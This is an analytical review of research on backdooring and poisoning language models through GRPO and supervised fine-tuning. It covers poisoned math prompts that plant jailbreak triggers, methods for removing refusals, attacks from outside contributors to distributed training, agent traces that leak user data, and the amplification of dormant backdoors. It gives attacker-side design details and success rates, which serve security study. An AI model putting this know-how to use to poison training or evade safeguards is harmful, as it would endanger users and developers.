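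The attack success rate overstates how often individual answers are harmful, because Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each triggered request and counted a success if any one of them was harmful. If the samples are independent, a rate of 75.7% is compatible with only 16% of individual answers being harmful, though the true share could be much higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report that the mean score for harmful behavior rose from 0.05 to 0.35, which is a large change, but the model is still far from always obeying its trigger. The safety scores are averages over eight answers, so they aren't on the same scale as the attack success rate.

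Training on the 200 poisoned prompts alone worked about as well as mixing them with thousands of clean problems (74.0% against 75.7% for Llama-3-8B on math), and the size of the clean dataset made little difference. This is probably because math problems, unlike Rando and Tramèr's clean prompts, don't teach the model to refuse. Mixing safety training into the same run might change the result.

The attack was less effective on larger Qwen2.5 models in all three tasks. Three models are too few to establish a trend, though, and the largest was still vulnerable, with a 64% attack success rate.

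Guo and colleagues also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Poisoned math training raised the attack success rate from 22.5% to 84.2%, and poisoned programming training raised it to 79.6%. The researchers conclude that longer reasoning strengthens the attack, since the rate was 87.0% for the longest chains of reasoning and 83.0% for the shortest. But the difference is four points, and the answers may have differed in other ways, so this is better evidence that reasoning didn't protect the model than that it strengthened the attack.

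### Prompts that sometimes fail

An ordinary harmful request attached to a math problem would make a poor poisoned prompt, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. Let $p$ be the share of completions to a prompt that earn the reward. If the reward is 1 or 0, the group's mean is $p$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$A_{\text{rewarded}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{unrewarded}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

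Multiplying each advantage by the share of completions that receive it gives $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for both the upward and the downward push. *DisCO* (2025) derives a similar weight, $p(1-p)$, for a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Both weights are largest when half the completions succeed and zero when all or none do. In groups of eight, 99% contain both outcomes when $p$ is one half, but only about 8% do when $p$ is 1%.

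So a prompt that the model always refuses can't plant the backdoor, and neither can one that it always obeys. Guo and colleagues therefore tested candidate prompts on other open-weight models before using them. They kept prompts that had drawn a correct answer along with harmful content, and among these preferred the ones with the most mixed results. They then removed each of these steps in turn, using Qwen2.5-7B and three public collections of harmful requests:

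| Poisoned prompts | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 59.0% | 64.5% | 72.0% |
| No preference for mixed results | 42.6% | 47.8% | 53.5% |
| No check that the prompt can succeed | 9.3% | 32.8% | 25.8% |
| Unpoisoned model, no trigger | 2.0% | 23.0% | 16.9% |

Prompts that nobody had checked for success planted almost no backdoor. The rates in the third row are close to those the trigger achieves on a model trained without poisoned prompts (18.0%, 31.0% and 21.4%). The preference for mixed results adds less, about 17 points.

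The spread of rewards on the poisoned prompts also shrank during training as harmful answers became more common. The formula predicts this if the model comes to succeed on nearly all of them, at which point it stops learning from them. A developer who saves computing time by discarding prompts that always produce the same outcome would therefore keep the attacker's prompts while they were still changing the model's behavior.

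### Imitation is cheaper but spreads less

Supervised fine-tuning plants a jailbreak more efficiently than reinforcement learning on the same budget. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-3B, training only on poisoned samples. In the table, "familiar harms" are requests like those in the other tests, and "unfamiliar harms" come from two collections of harmful agent tasks and malicious programming requests.

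| Training | Familiar harms | Unfamiliar harms | Safety score without trigger | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 21.7% | 33.6 | 45.6 |
| SFT, 50 samples | 67.4% | 27.4% | 29.3 | 44.5 |
| SFT, 100 samples | 76.6% | 32.8% | 27.6 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 200 samples | 78.8% | 38.9% | 25.5 | 42.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 prompts | 68.9% | 81.9% | 32.1 | 45.5 |

Fifty SFT samples had about the same effect on familiar harms as 200 prompts in reinforcement learning. With 200 samples, SFT did better on familiar harms but reached only 38.9% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 81.9% for reinforcement learning. It also reduced the model's ability and ordinary safety more than reinforcement learning did. A third method, based on Rando and Tramèr's poisoned human feedback, produced the weakest backdoor.

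Guo and colleagues argue that the gap in transfer arises because SFT memorizes particular answers, while reinforcement learning amplifies whatever harmful behavior the model already has. This is plausible because in reinforcement learning the model generates the harmful text itself. That text varies from one completion to the next, and the rewarded completions reliably share only compliance.

But the comparison is not a fair test of the two algorithms. The SFT backdoor's trigger was a single made-up word, while the reinforcement-learning backdoor's trigger was a long instruction that steers the model toward complying, which may account for part of the 81.9%. The SFT data also had no clean examples of the model refusing the same kind of request. Sanderson and colleagues included such examples, and their SFT backdoor rarely activated without its trigger. A better SFT setup might therefore narrow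 the gap in safety, and perhaps in transfer too.

### A trigger that is partly a jailbreak

Guo and colleagues' trigger increased harmful answers even in a model that had not been poisoned, unlike Rando and Tramèr's "SUDO", which had no effect without poisoning. On the original Qwen2.5-7B, Guo and colleagues' trigger raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.0% to 18.0% on JailbreakBench, from 23.0% to 31.0% on HarmBench and from 16.9% to 21.4% on StrongREJECT.

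These figures also cast doubt on the baselines in the main results. The 13.9% reported there for the original Qwen2.5-7B almost exactly matches its average over the three collections without the trigger; with the trigger, the average is 23.5%. If the other baselines also omit the trigger, the gains in the main results include the trigger's own effect as a jailbreak. For this model, poisoning accounts for about 42 points over the three collections, compared with the 51 that a baseline without the trigger suggests.

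That is still a real backdoor, but its value to an attacker is less clear. PAP, a known jailbreak method that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques, reached 76.0%, 62.0% and 84.2% on the unpoisoned model, against 59.0%, 64.5% and 72.0% for the backdoor. An attacker could therefore get harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B without poisoning it, although combining the trigger with PAP did raise the rates to 90.0%, 72.5% and 95.5%. The backdoor would matter more in a model that withstands ordinary jailbreaks, but the attack might not work there, because it needs the model to comply some of the time during training.

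The results also depend on the judge. The figures above come from a judge that labels answers safe or unsafe. A second judge, which also accounts for how specific and useful the harmful answer is, gave the backdoored model only 30.5, 42.6 and 39.5 out of 100 on the same three collections.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the length of the trigger makes it easier to detect. A long block of instructions is more noticeable in a chat log than a single odd word, even if the attacker varies its style. They also say that the method is impractical for classification tasks and that they have used it only to plant jailbreaks. The defenses they tried on the finished models had limited effect, but the attack would be easier to spot in the training data. A request for help with a crime is much more noticeable among math problems than in a harmlessness dataset, and a simple safety filter on incoming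 prompts would presumably catch many of the 200 poisoned prompts.

### Training on a single example

Some experiments with GRPO need far fewer than 200 prompts. PulseAugur's news summary *Single biased example can break LLM alignment, study finds* reports that Naihao Deng, Yilun Zhu and colleagues applied GRPO to a single biased example in *It Takes One to Bias Them All* (2026), and that the models began to reason from stereotypes about other groups and on other tests. This is not a backdoor, because the planted behavior has no trigger, but it suggests that one question can teach a general habit when its reward favors it.

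*One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks* (Deng, Arif and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, helps explain how this could happen. It trained models in the opposite direction, using one question from BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ questions often describe two people and ask which one did something, when the text gives no way to know. GRPO on one such question raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 79.9% to 92.9%, mostly within the first few dozen training steps. The choice of question made little difference, as accuracy ranged from 87.8% to 92.9% across eight different questions.

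The model had learned to answer "Not enough information" when the text singles out no one, but it had not become fairer in any deep sense. Showing it the example in the prompt, without any training, raised accuracy to 99.0%, so the model could already follow the rule and GRPO only made it do so by default. An attacker faces the same limit and can expect one example to bring out a habit the model already has, but not to teach it a phrase it would never write.

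These experiments also don't show that an outsider could do the same damage by slipping one question into a company's dataset. When GRPO runs on one question, every update comes from that question. One poisoned prompt among 8,000 would supply about 1/8,000 of the training data, and the other prompts might counteract its effect.

### When the attacker sets the reward

An attacker who runs the training can reward harm directly, so they don't need to tie a harmful request to a math problem. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, did this with a single, fairly mild request and no example answer. A language model acting as judge gave higher scores to answers that complied in harmful detail. They tried the method on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The rate of harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rose from 13% to 93% on a test covering 44 kinds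 of harm, and the models kept most of their general ability. On a measure that multiplies the rate of harmful answers by retained ability, training on the single request scored 79% on average, close to the 81% from a larger set of requests.

This method removes a model's refusals for all users, with no trigger. It is a risk for models with public weights, but it has little to do with poisoned data, since the attacker chooses the reward and trains their own copy.

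*bi-GRPO* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added the trigger. Its attacker also needs the model's weights, and then passes the altered model on to others. The model answers each of 1,000 prompts with and without the trigger, and an automatic safety classifier judges the answers in pairs. The reward is highest when the answer with the trigger is harmful and the one without it is safe. Ji, Wu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty so the model could move far from its starting point.

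Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 98.9% to 100% of triggered requests across five test sets. Without the trigger, the rate was below 4% on four of the sets and between 7.9% and 12.1% on the fifth. But the classifier used to measure these rates is from the same family as the one that supplied the reward, so the models had been trained to satisfy a similar classifier. With a different classifier, the triggered rate for Llama-2-7B was 88.7% to 96.4%, still far higher than the rate Guo and colleagues achieved with eight tries per request.

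Much of this came from the pairing. When Ji and colleagues scored each answer separately, the attack success rate settled at a lower level. When they also stopped sampling answers in pairs, it was even harder for the model to separate the two cases. Someone who can only add prompts to a dataset has no such control over what the model does when the trigger is absent.

Ji and colleagues also reran Rando and Tramèr's attack on Llama-2-7B for comparison. As in the original experiment, many of the poisoned model's answers were too short to be useful. GPT-4 compared harmful answers from four methods and picked that model's as the most useful 1% of the time and bi-GRPO's 79% of the time.

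## Crafted trajectories supplied by outside contributors

Some training runs are open to outside contributors, whose computers generate the completions, so these runs lack the trusted operator that Sanderson and colleagues assumed. An attacker who joins such a run can write the planted behavior directly into a completion instead of waiting for the model to produce it.

### Why training runs accept completions from strangers

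In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, most of the computing power goes into generating completions. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company Prime Intellect used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on math and programming problems. Generating the completions took 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as updating the model. Each step needed 4,096 completions, 16 for each of 256 prompts. Groups in which every completion earned the same reward didn't count, so more than 4,096 had to be generated.

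This work is easy to hand out. Prime Intellect updated the model on its own machines and let anyone with suitable hardware generate completions. Sending the model's 62 gigabytes of weights to contributors took 14 minutes on average, but a completion of several thousand tokens is only tens of kilobytes of text. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, most by online handle. The company checked whether submitted text came from the right model and assigned prompts by a fixed formula so that contributors could not pick easy ones.

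Gensyn, another company, built a system with no central trainer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Passamani Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO). Each participant trains their own model and broadcasts questions, answer keys and completions as plain text, which others can add to their training data. In a test with eight small models, total reward was 94% higher when each model took half its training data from the others than when each trained alone. Thousands of volunteers later joined a public demonstration, in which each model sampled other participants' completions at random, without filtering.

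An early observation by Amico and colleagues suggests how quickly habits can spread this way. They soon removed a reward for correct formatting because the right format spread through the group almost immediately without that reward. But correct formatting still helped a completion earn reward, since the checker gives a point only if it can find the answer. A phrase like "Fair winds" doesn't help in this way, so the observation doesn't show that it would spread too.

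### One score for every word

In a paper published in the Findings of ACL in July 2026, Blagoev and colleagues tested whether useless text would spread. Two of the three authors work at Gensyn. Their attacker adds irrelevant text to a correct solution and submits the result. The solution still earns the full reward, and its single advantage reinforces the added text along with the rest. Blagoev and colleagues argue that rewards for individual steps would not prevent this, because those rewards are also based on particular features rather than on every word.

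Because the attacker puts the phrase only in correct solutions, cuts to its probability in wrong ones don't cancel the boosts.

Training also pushes harder on the phrase than on the solution around it. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. For a token that appears in the completion, an update pushes the raw score up in proportion to

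$$A_i\,\big(1 - \pi(\text{token})\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the completion's advantage and $\pi(\text{token})$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. With an advantage of 1.73, the push is 0.09 for a token the model already expects with 95% probability, and 1.73 for a token it expects with 0.1% probability. Most words in a routine solution are predictable, so a surprising phrase receives a large part of the update.

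A trainer could limit the influence of text that its own model would be unlikely to write by weighting each token by the receiving model's probability for it, divided by the sender's. If an attacker always writes a phrase that the receiving model rarely produces, the sender's probability is 1 and the weight is tiny. But the trainer would have to rely on the attacker to report that probability. SAPO instead has participants treat incoming text as their own, "regardless of how unlikely" it is, and Blagoev and colleagues did the same in their experiments.

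Outside text can also enter a completion through a tool. Lai and colleagues controlled a server that added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers. Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its completions, and GRPO reinforced it along with the answer. After training, the model named that brand on 68% of new questions about 3D printers, up from 7%.

### Four planted behaviors

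Blagoev and colleagues divided the work in two ways. In horizontal training, all participants answer the same prompts, and each supplies some of the completions in every group. In vertical training, each participant picks some prompts and supplies the whole group of completions for each one.

Most experiments had four participants, one of them malicious. The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters for math and the coding version of the same size for programming. Each iteration used 32 prompts with 12 completions each, and the attacker supplied 96 of the 384 completions (25%). The table shows the results on the honest participants' models over 100 iterations, averaged over five runs.

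| Planted behavior | Training | What the attacker submits | Result on honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Horizontal | Correct solutions that start with "All hail to the thief" | Nearly 100% of completions by iteration 40 |
| Longer answers | Vertical | The longest top-scoring answer out of 80 that the model wrote | Length more than doubled |
| A false sum | Vertical | Solutions in which 2 and 2 make 5 but the final answer is right | About 90% |
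| The attacker's code library | Horizontal | Correct programs that use the library for some of the arithmetic | Just over 50% |

The phrase did not have to relate to the task. In another test, the attacker put the nonsense words "Gleeb Glorp Glub" at the start of every sentence, and the honest models learned to do the same. In the first 15 iterations, models often wrote the target phrase with a word or two wrong.

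The false sum is harder to plant because the attacker's solution must contain the error and still earn the reward. In one submitted solution, two cartons of milk at $2 each cost $5, but the next line adds $4 to the bill, so the total is correct. The honest models learned the false sum without learning to correct for it. In one completion, a model calculated 2 + 2 = 5 rides, multiplied by the price of a ride, and got the wrong answer. Accuracy fell significantly on test questions that involved adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

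A wrong final answer earns no reward, but GRPO can correct the error only if some completions in the group avoid it. Once nearly all of an honest model's completions contain the false sum and fail, they earn the same reward and the group provides no training signal. Meanwhile, the attacker keeps submitting false sums that earn the full reward. This may explain why the rate stayed near 90%. Many of the attack's failures were other wrong sums, such as 2 + 2 = 3, which Blagoev and colleagues did not count as successes.

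The library attack was the least successful, partly because many programs did not need the library's four basic arithmetic functions. Some models also invented a function that the library did not have. The honest models' rewards dropped significantly during this attack and slightly during the phrase attack, so a participant watching the rewards might have noticed something wrong.

Withholding the answer key from contributors would not prevent these attacks. When Blagoev and colleagues did so, the attacker generated several solutions to each problem and assumed that the most common answer was correct. The phrase and the longer answers spread about as well as before. A KL penalty with a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.01 or 0.1 also gave little protection, and it slowed honest learning. INTELLECT-2 used a much weaker penalty, with a $\beta$ of 0.001.

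### How large a share the attacker needs

Adding more poisoned completions to a group does not always strengthen the attack, because each one's reward is compared with those of the other poisoned completions as well as the honest ones. If a share $p$ of the group is poisoned and earns 1, while all the honest completions earn 0, the total push toward the attacker's text is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, as it was for Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts.

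One poisoned completion among 12 produces more than half the total push of six. Its advantage is 3.32, and the total push is 0.28. With three poisoned completions, each has an advantage of 1.73 and the total is 0.43. With six, each has an advantage of 1 and the total reaches its maximum of 0.50.

The push shrinks as the honest models improve. If a share $q$ of the honest completions also earn a reward of 1, the mean reward rises to $\mu = p + (1-p)q$, and the total push becomes $p\sqrt{(1-\mu)/\mu}$. The table gives this value for groups of 12.

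| Poisoned completions | No honest answers right | One third right | Two thirds right | All right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 3 of 12 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 6 of 12 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 |

An attacker in horizontal training therefore has the most influence while the honest models still get many problems wrong. The experiments fit this pattern. The phrase attack failed when the share of malicious completions was very small. Most of the attacks took longer on models with 3 billion parameters, which solved more problems, though the success rate still passed 50% after 20 iterations. Developers also tend to choose problems that the model often gets wrong, because it has more to learn from them, which preserves the attacker's influence. Jaghouar and colleagues, for instance, removed problems that a smaller model solved too easily.

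In vertical training, the attacker writes the whole group of answers, so the attack doesn't depend on the honest models' mistakes. Blagoev and colleagues point out that making half the answers poisoned and correct and the other half nonsense keeps the total push at 0.50 however good the other models are. Reducing the share of malicious participants hardly weakened the false-sum attack, which used vertical training. That attack also relies on choosing the problems, so a rule like INTELLECT-2's, which assigns prompts by formula, would at least slow it down.

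It's unclear how often a single attacker could supply 25% of the completions. If the 18 contributors that Jaghouar and colleagues thank had done equal work, each would have supplied less than 6%. But contributions can be very unequal. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a live network that pays strangers for completions to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One graphics processor running the standard software produced about 128 completions in six minutes, while the largest contributor produced more than 7,000. The payment formula is designed to favor large contributors.

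Blagoev and colleagues wrote that they knew of no active system that paid participants for this kind of work. Templar Research describes one, in which some contributors tampered with their completions by changing the opening words to include shortcuts or the answer itself. The completions became much shorter because the model no longer had to work the problem out. The contributors presumably did this for money, since they earned more for submitting more completions. They don't seem to have been trying to plant a behavior, but the incident shows that outsiders do edit the text when they have a reason to.

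### Text the attacker writes and text the attacker selects

The attacker who aims to make answers longer has the model produce 80 completions for each question and submits, unedited, the longest of those with the highest reward. Because each submission is a correct answer that the model itself wrote, a check on how likely the model was to write the text will find nothing wrong, and a second model acting as judge will detect only wordiness.

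Selecting for length works well because answers vary in length. If the lengths follow a bell curve, the longest of 80 answers will be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. As the model learns to write longer answers, the attacker's next selection starts from a higher average, so the effect can build up. The attack was stronger in horizontal training and on the 3-billion-parameter models. Raising the length limit from 1,024 tokens to 1,280 or 1,536 did not strengthen it much.

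Selection is far less useful for a specific phrase. If the model writes "Fair winds" in one answer out of a hundred, a batch of 80 answers has a 55% chance of containing it. At one in a thousand, the chance is 8%, and at one in a million it is practically zero. An attacker who wants a rare phrase has to write it themselves, and the unlikely words can reveal the attack.

Selection may also plant traits that are less visible than length. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tests a method that picks pairs from an existing preference dataset. For each pair, the method measures how much an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic" increases a model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one. It keeps the pairs with the largest increase, then trains another model on them using DPO, without the instruction. The pairs appear unrelated to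 sycophancy, yet the trained model becomes more sycophantic than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

The result of that experiment may not carry over to GRPO, because DPO compares two fixed answers and whoever selects the pairs controls the whole training set, while an outside contributor to GRPO supplies only part of it. But the result is a reason to doubt that authentic completions are harmless just because a reader finds nothing suspicious in them.

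### Which of these behaviors are backdoors

The phrase and the longer answers have no trigger, so a spot check would probably expose them. The library also appears in ordinary programs without a trigger. However, Blagoev and colleagues note that its owner could keep the code harmless during training and add something malicious after the model is in use. The attacker could then switch on the harm from outside the model.

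The false sum comes closest to a backdoor because it appears only in problems that involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2, so an owner who tested the model on other problems would not see it. But the condition that triggers the error is also the subject of the false belief, as it was when Hillel and colleagues used votes to teach a model false facts about an invented animal. An attacker therefore has no separate signal to include in one problem and leave out of another. The condition is also too common in simple arithmetic to stay hidden for long.

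For a triggered version, the attacker would have to submit correct solutions containing "Fair winds" to marigold questions only. Honest participants would provide contrasting examples by answering all the other questions normally. This would be easier in vertical training, where the attacker could pick marigold questions, or write them in a system like SAPO, where participants share their own questions. In horizontal training, the trigger would have to already appear in the shared prompts. If it appeared in 1% of them, a batch of 32 prompts would include a triggered one about every third iteration.

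Blagoev and colleagues did not test such an attack. It is unknown whether the phrase would spread to questions without the trigger, or how many triggered groups the attacker would need. The false sum is some evidence that honest models can learn a behavior that depends on the prompt. When Lai and colleagues tested a trigger, the planted behavior also stayed mostly confined to triggered prompts during GRPO, but they had planted it beforehand through SFT.

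*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) used a different method to plant a backdoor during decentralized SFT, in which each participant holds a few of the model's layers. The attacker controlled one of four blocks of layers in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Before the shared training began, the attacker trained that block in a copy of the model so that the copy would comply with harmful requests containing "SUDO". During the shared training, the attacker added the resulting change to the real block in small steps. With the trigger, the share of safe answers fell from 80% to 6%.

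This attack alters the weights directly and uses no poisoned trajectories. Ersoy and colleagues write that it would also work in reinforcement learning, but they tested it only with SFT.

### Poisoned agent traces

Developers often train a smaller model on agent trajectories (also called traces) that they buy, download, or generate with a stronger model. *Malice in Agentland* studies what happens when some of these traces contain a backdoor. In a poisoned trace, the trigger appears in a web page or a tool's output, and the agent's next action sends the user's private information to the attacker's server.

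The experiments used the benchmarks τ-Bench, in which the agent handles customer service for a shop by calling tools, and WebArena, in which it browses websites. The attacker either supplied poisoned traces directly or tampered with the web pages or tool outputs that a stronger model, the teacher, read while collecting traces, adding hidden instructions to leak the information. The teacher followed the instructions, and its trace then entered the dataset of the smaller model, the student.

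| Benchmark and attack | Poisoned samples | Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench, supplied traces | 40 | SFT | 0% |
| τ-Bench, supplied traces | 80 | SFT | 1.0% |
| τ-Bench, supplied traces | 100 | SFT | 97.1% |
| WebArena, supplied traces | 454 | SFT | 99.1% |
| τ-Bench, tampered tool | 200 | SFT | 100% |
| WebArena, tampered web pages | 1,242 | SFT | 91.7% |
| τ-Bench, supplied traces | 200 | SFT, then GRPO on clean tasks | 99.6% |

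All of these backdoors come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the student imitates every action in the trace. The τ-Bench dataset contained about 4,000 samples and the WebArena dataset more than 45,000, and the attacks poisoned between 1% and 5% of the data. The jump from 1.0% to 97.1% between 80 and 100 samples is so steep that the exact threshold probably depends on the details of the training run. With 5% of the τ-Bench data poisoned, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters leaked the information in more than 99% of triggered tasks, compared with 47% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

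The poisoned models completed ordinary tasks about as well as clean ones, partly because leaking information does not stop the agent from finishing its task. A different planted action, which sent the web agent to the attacker's site, succeeded in only 69% of triggered tasks and reduced the agent's task success to 5%. The wording of the trigger also mattered. At the same 5% poisoning rate in WebArena, a trigger that read like normal accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a string of random codes of the same length.

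The results for tampered tools and web pages partly reflect ordinary prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it processes. The trigger in those tests was the same hidden instruction that the teacher model had followed. Without training on the poisoned traces, that instruction succeeded 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The training raised those rates by 83 and 51 percentage points.

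Only the last row of the table involves reinforcement learning. The researchers took a model that already had a backdoor and trained it with GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. After three passes, its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. They conclude that a reward based only on the outcome does not discourage the hidden behavior. But the trigger never appeared in those 200 tasks, so even a reward that penalized leaks would rarely have applied.

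Nobody in these experiments submitted a poisoned agent trace to a GRPO run, but the mechanism Blagoev and colleagues describe suggests that this could work. If a trace leaked the user's data and still completed the task, every action in it, including the leak, would earn the full reward.

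## When reinforcement learning amplifies a rare planted behavior

Clean reinforcement learning barely changed the data-leaking backdoor in *Malice in Agentland*, but Lai and colleagues found that it can amplify a rare planted behavior. Their models showed the behavior in at most 0.2% of completions before GRPO training on clean data, and in 40% to 98% of completions to training prompts afterward. A planted behavior that is almost unmeasurable but can emerge with later training is called a dormant backdoor.

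### Three premises and three cases

Reinforcement learning should amplify a rare planted behavior if the model sometimes produces it during training, completions that contain it receive higher rewards on average than other completions to the same prompts, and nothing else in the training, such as a safety reward or a strong KL penalty, cancels that advantage. Each update then makes the behavior slightly more common, so the next batch contains more of it to reward.

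Suppose a model writes "Fair winds" in one out of a thousand answers to questions about marigolds. Reinforcement learning makes the phrase more common if those answers score higher than the rest, and rarer if they score lower. If the phrase never appears during training, it can't be rewarded or penalized, so the model's tendency to write it stays roughly the same.

A behavior can go unsampled because it is extremely rare or because its trigger is missing, as it was in *Malice in Agentland*. A behavior that is sampled but doesn't affect the score also tends to stay near its starting rate.

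### Why the rise starts slowly

If each completion has probability $p$ of containing a behavior, the chance that at least one in a group of $G$ completions contains it is $1-(1-p)^G$. With eight completions and a $p$ of 0.1%, about 0.8% of groups contain the behavior.

To see how fast the behavior grows, suppose the model has only two possible responses to a prompt. It gives the planted one with probability $p$ and the ordinary one otherwise, and their average rewards are $r_1$ and $r_2$. The expected reward is $J = p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2$. The difference between the model's raw scores for the two responses is the log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since $\frac{dp}{dL} = p(1-p)$, the push on the log-odds is

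$$\frac{dJ}{dL} = p(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

The sign of the reward gap $r_1 - r_2$ determines whether the behavior grows or shrinks, and the push vanishes when $p$ is zero.

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes the start very slow. If training moves the log-odds at exactly this rate, and one unit of time is the inverse of the learning rate times the reward gap, a behavior takes about 1,013 units to rise from 0.1% to 50%. Reaching 1% takes 905 units, going from there to 10% takes another 95, and the rest takes 13. Starting from 0.01% takes about ten times as long. On a training chart, the behavior's frequency looks flat for most of the run and then rises sharply.

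GRPO amplifies a rare behavior somewhat sooner, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives a rare success a larger advantage. But a single rewarded completion in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.65 whether its probability was 1% or one in a million, so the rarer behavior still receives much less reinforcement because it is sampled less often.

Reinforcement learning is slow to amplify a rare behavior, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) doesn't have this delay. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyzed a simple choice problem in which $p$ is the probability of the correct choice. They derived a learning signal proportional to $p(1-p)$ for reinforcement learning and to $1-p$ for supervised learning. When $p$ is 0.1%, the supervised signal is a thousand times as large. An attacker would therefore use SFT to plant a behavior and reinforcement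 learning to amplify it.

A flat start can have causes other than a rare behavior becoming more frequent. Schaul and colleagues also found plateaus that arise when learning one task slows learning another, and *Predictable GRPO* (2026) attributes a slow start in reward curves to inertia in the optimizer.

The AI company Reflection used almost the same equation when it trained its 501-billion-parameter model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), researchers measured how common a behavior was after SFT and how much better it scored than its alternatives. After fitting one learning constant on a single run, they could predict whether an unwanted behavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A related equation predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

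Reflection also deliberately planted a useful behavior in the model, which was to admit when it didn't know an answer. The model rarely did so, which left reinforcement learning little to reward. Researchers therefore added SFT examples of the model declining to answer, then chose training questions on which it declined only some of the time.

### A test with a movie quote

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested how much a behavior's starting rate matters. They rewarded four models for producing the box-of-chocolates line from *Forrest Gump*, with no reward for near misses. They then repeated the experiment after using SFT to make the models produce the quote more often.

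| Model | Original rate | After reinforcement learning | Rate raised by SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Qwen2-7B followed the expected curve, staying flat for about 40 steps before it converged. The four original models differ in size as well as starting rate, but comparisons within each model hold size constant. Qwen3-1.7B, for instance, ended at 10% or 98.7% depending on how often it produced the quote at the start.

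No single starting rate guarantees that reinforcement learning will succeed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially answered a competition math problem correctly 3.9% of the time, slightly above Qwen2-7B's starting rate on the quote, but reached only 10.2% with training.

Partial credit changes this. The same model reached 92.2% when a judge rewarded each correct step of the math problem, and Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% when Clay and colleagues scored the quote by how closely the text matched it. An all-or-nothing automatic check therefore protects against very rare behaviors, but a reward with partial credit may not if the partial credit leads toward the planted behavior.

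### A planted habit of asking a server

Lai and colleagues used SFT to plant a behavior in which the model sends the user's question to an outside server and uses the reply. This behavior improves the model's answers. The attacker runs the server, sees every question the model forwards, and controls the replies, but cannot alter the reinforcement-learning stage.

The server looked up answers in public datasets and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for anything else. In the experiments, the lookup covered every training and test question. The prompts didn't mention that the model had tools, so it learned to call the server entirely from SFT.

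The researchers first tested a version with no trigger. On Qwen3-8B, they report that the call rate stayed at 0% for the first 144 steps of GRPO, then rose sharply to nearly 100% by step 300. By step 600, the model also called the server on about 20% of questions from two held-out datasets, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the call rate began rising as early as step 40 and reached about 98% on training prompts and 13% on held-out ones. Three more Haiku runs with different random seeds showed amplification too, but reached only 40% to 65% on training prompts.

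The rate on Qwen3-8B was probably very low but above zero during those 144 steps. With 16 prompts per step and four completions per prompt, the model produced 9,216 completions by step 144. Lai and colleagues also report that completions that called the server began to earn a higher advantage around step 80, so some completions must have called it by then.

The advantage of calling the server peaked near 0.9 around step 175, while the call rate was climbing, and shrank after step 200. By then, most completions in a group called the server, so they were being compared mainly with each other.

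Another run, with 500 poisoned examples, shows why GRPO favored the server. Accuracy on the training datasets rose from 44% to 97% as the rate of calls to the server rose from 2% to 97%, and most of that improvement came from the server rather than the model.

This run also allows a rough check of the $p(1-p)$ formula. The call rate reached 28% at step 64, 53% at step 80 and 81% at step 96. Based on the speed of learning between steps 64 and 96, the formula predicts that going from 2% to 28% would take about 150 steps, but the model took at most 64. The formula gets the general shape right but overestimates the delay, probably because GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes and the Adam optimizer enlarges small updates.

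Amplification failed when the planted habit was too weak. Lai and colleagues trained another Qwen3-8B checkpoint with a lower poisoning rate of 2%, and the same 600 steps of GRPO did not bring out the behavior. The behavior may have been too rare to show up in training. Those steps produce 38,400 completions, so a behavior with a one-in-100,000 chance of appearing in any one completion would have only about a one-in-three chance of appearing even once. The result doesn't establish a threshold, because an appendix puts the poisoned share of the SFT data below 1%, which conflicts with calling 2% the lower rate.

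### Adding a trigger

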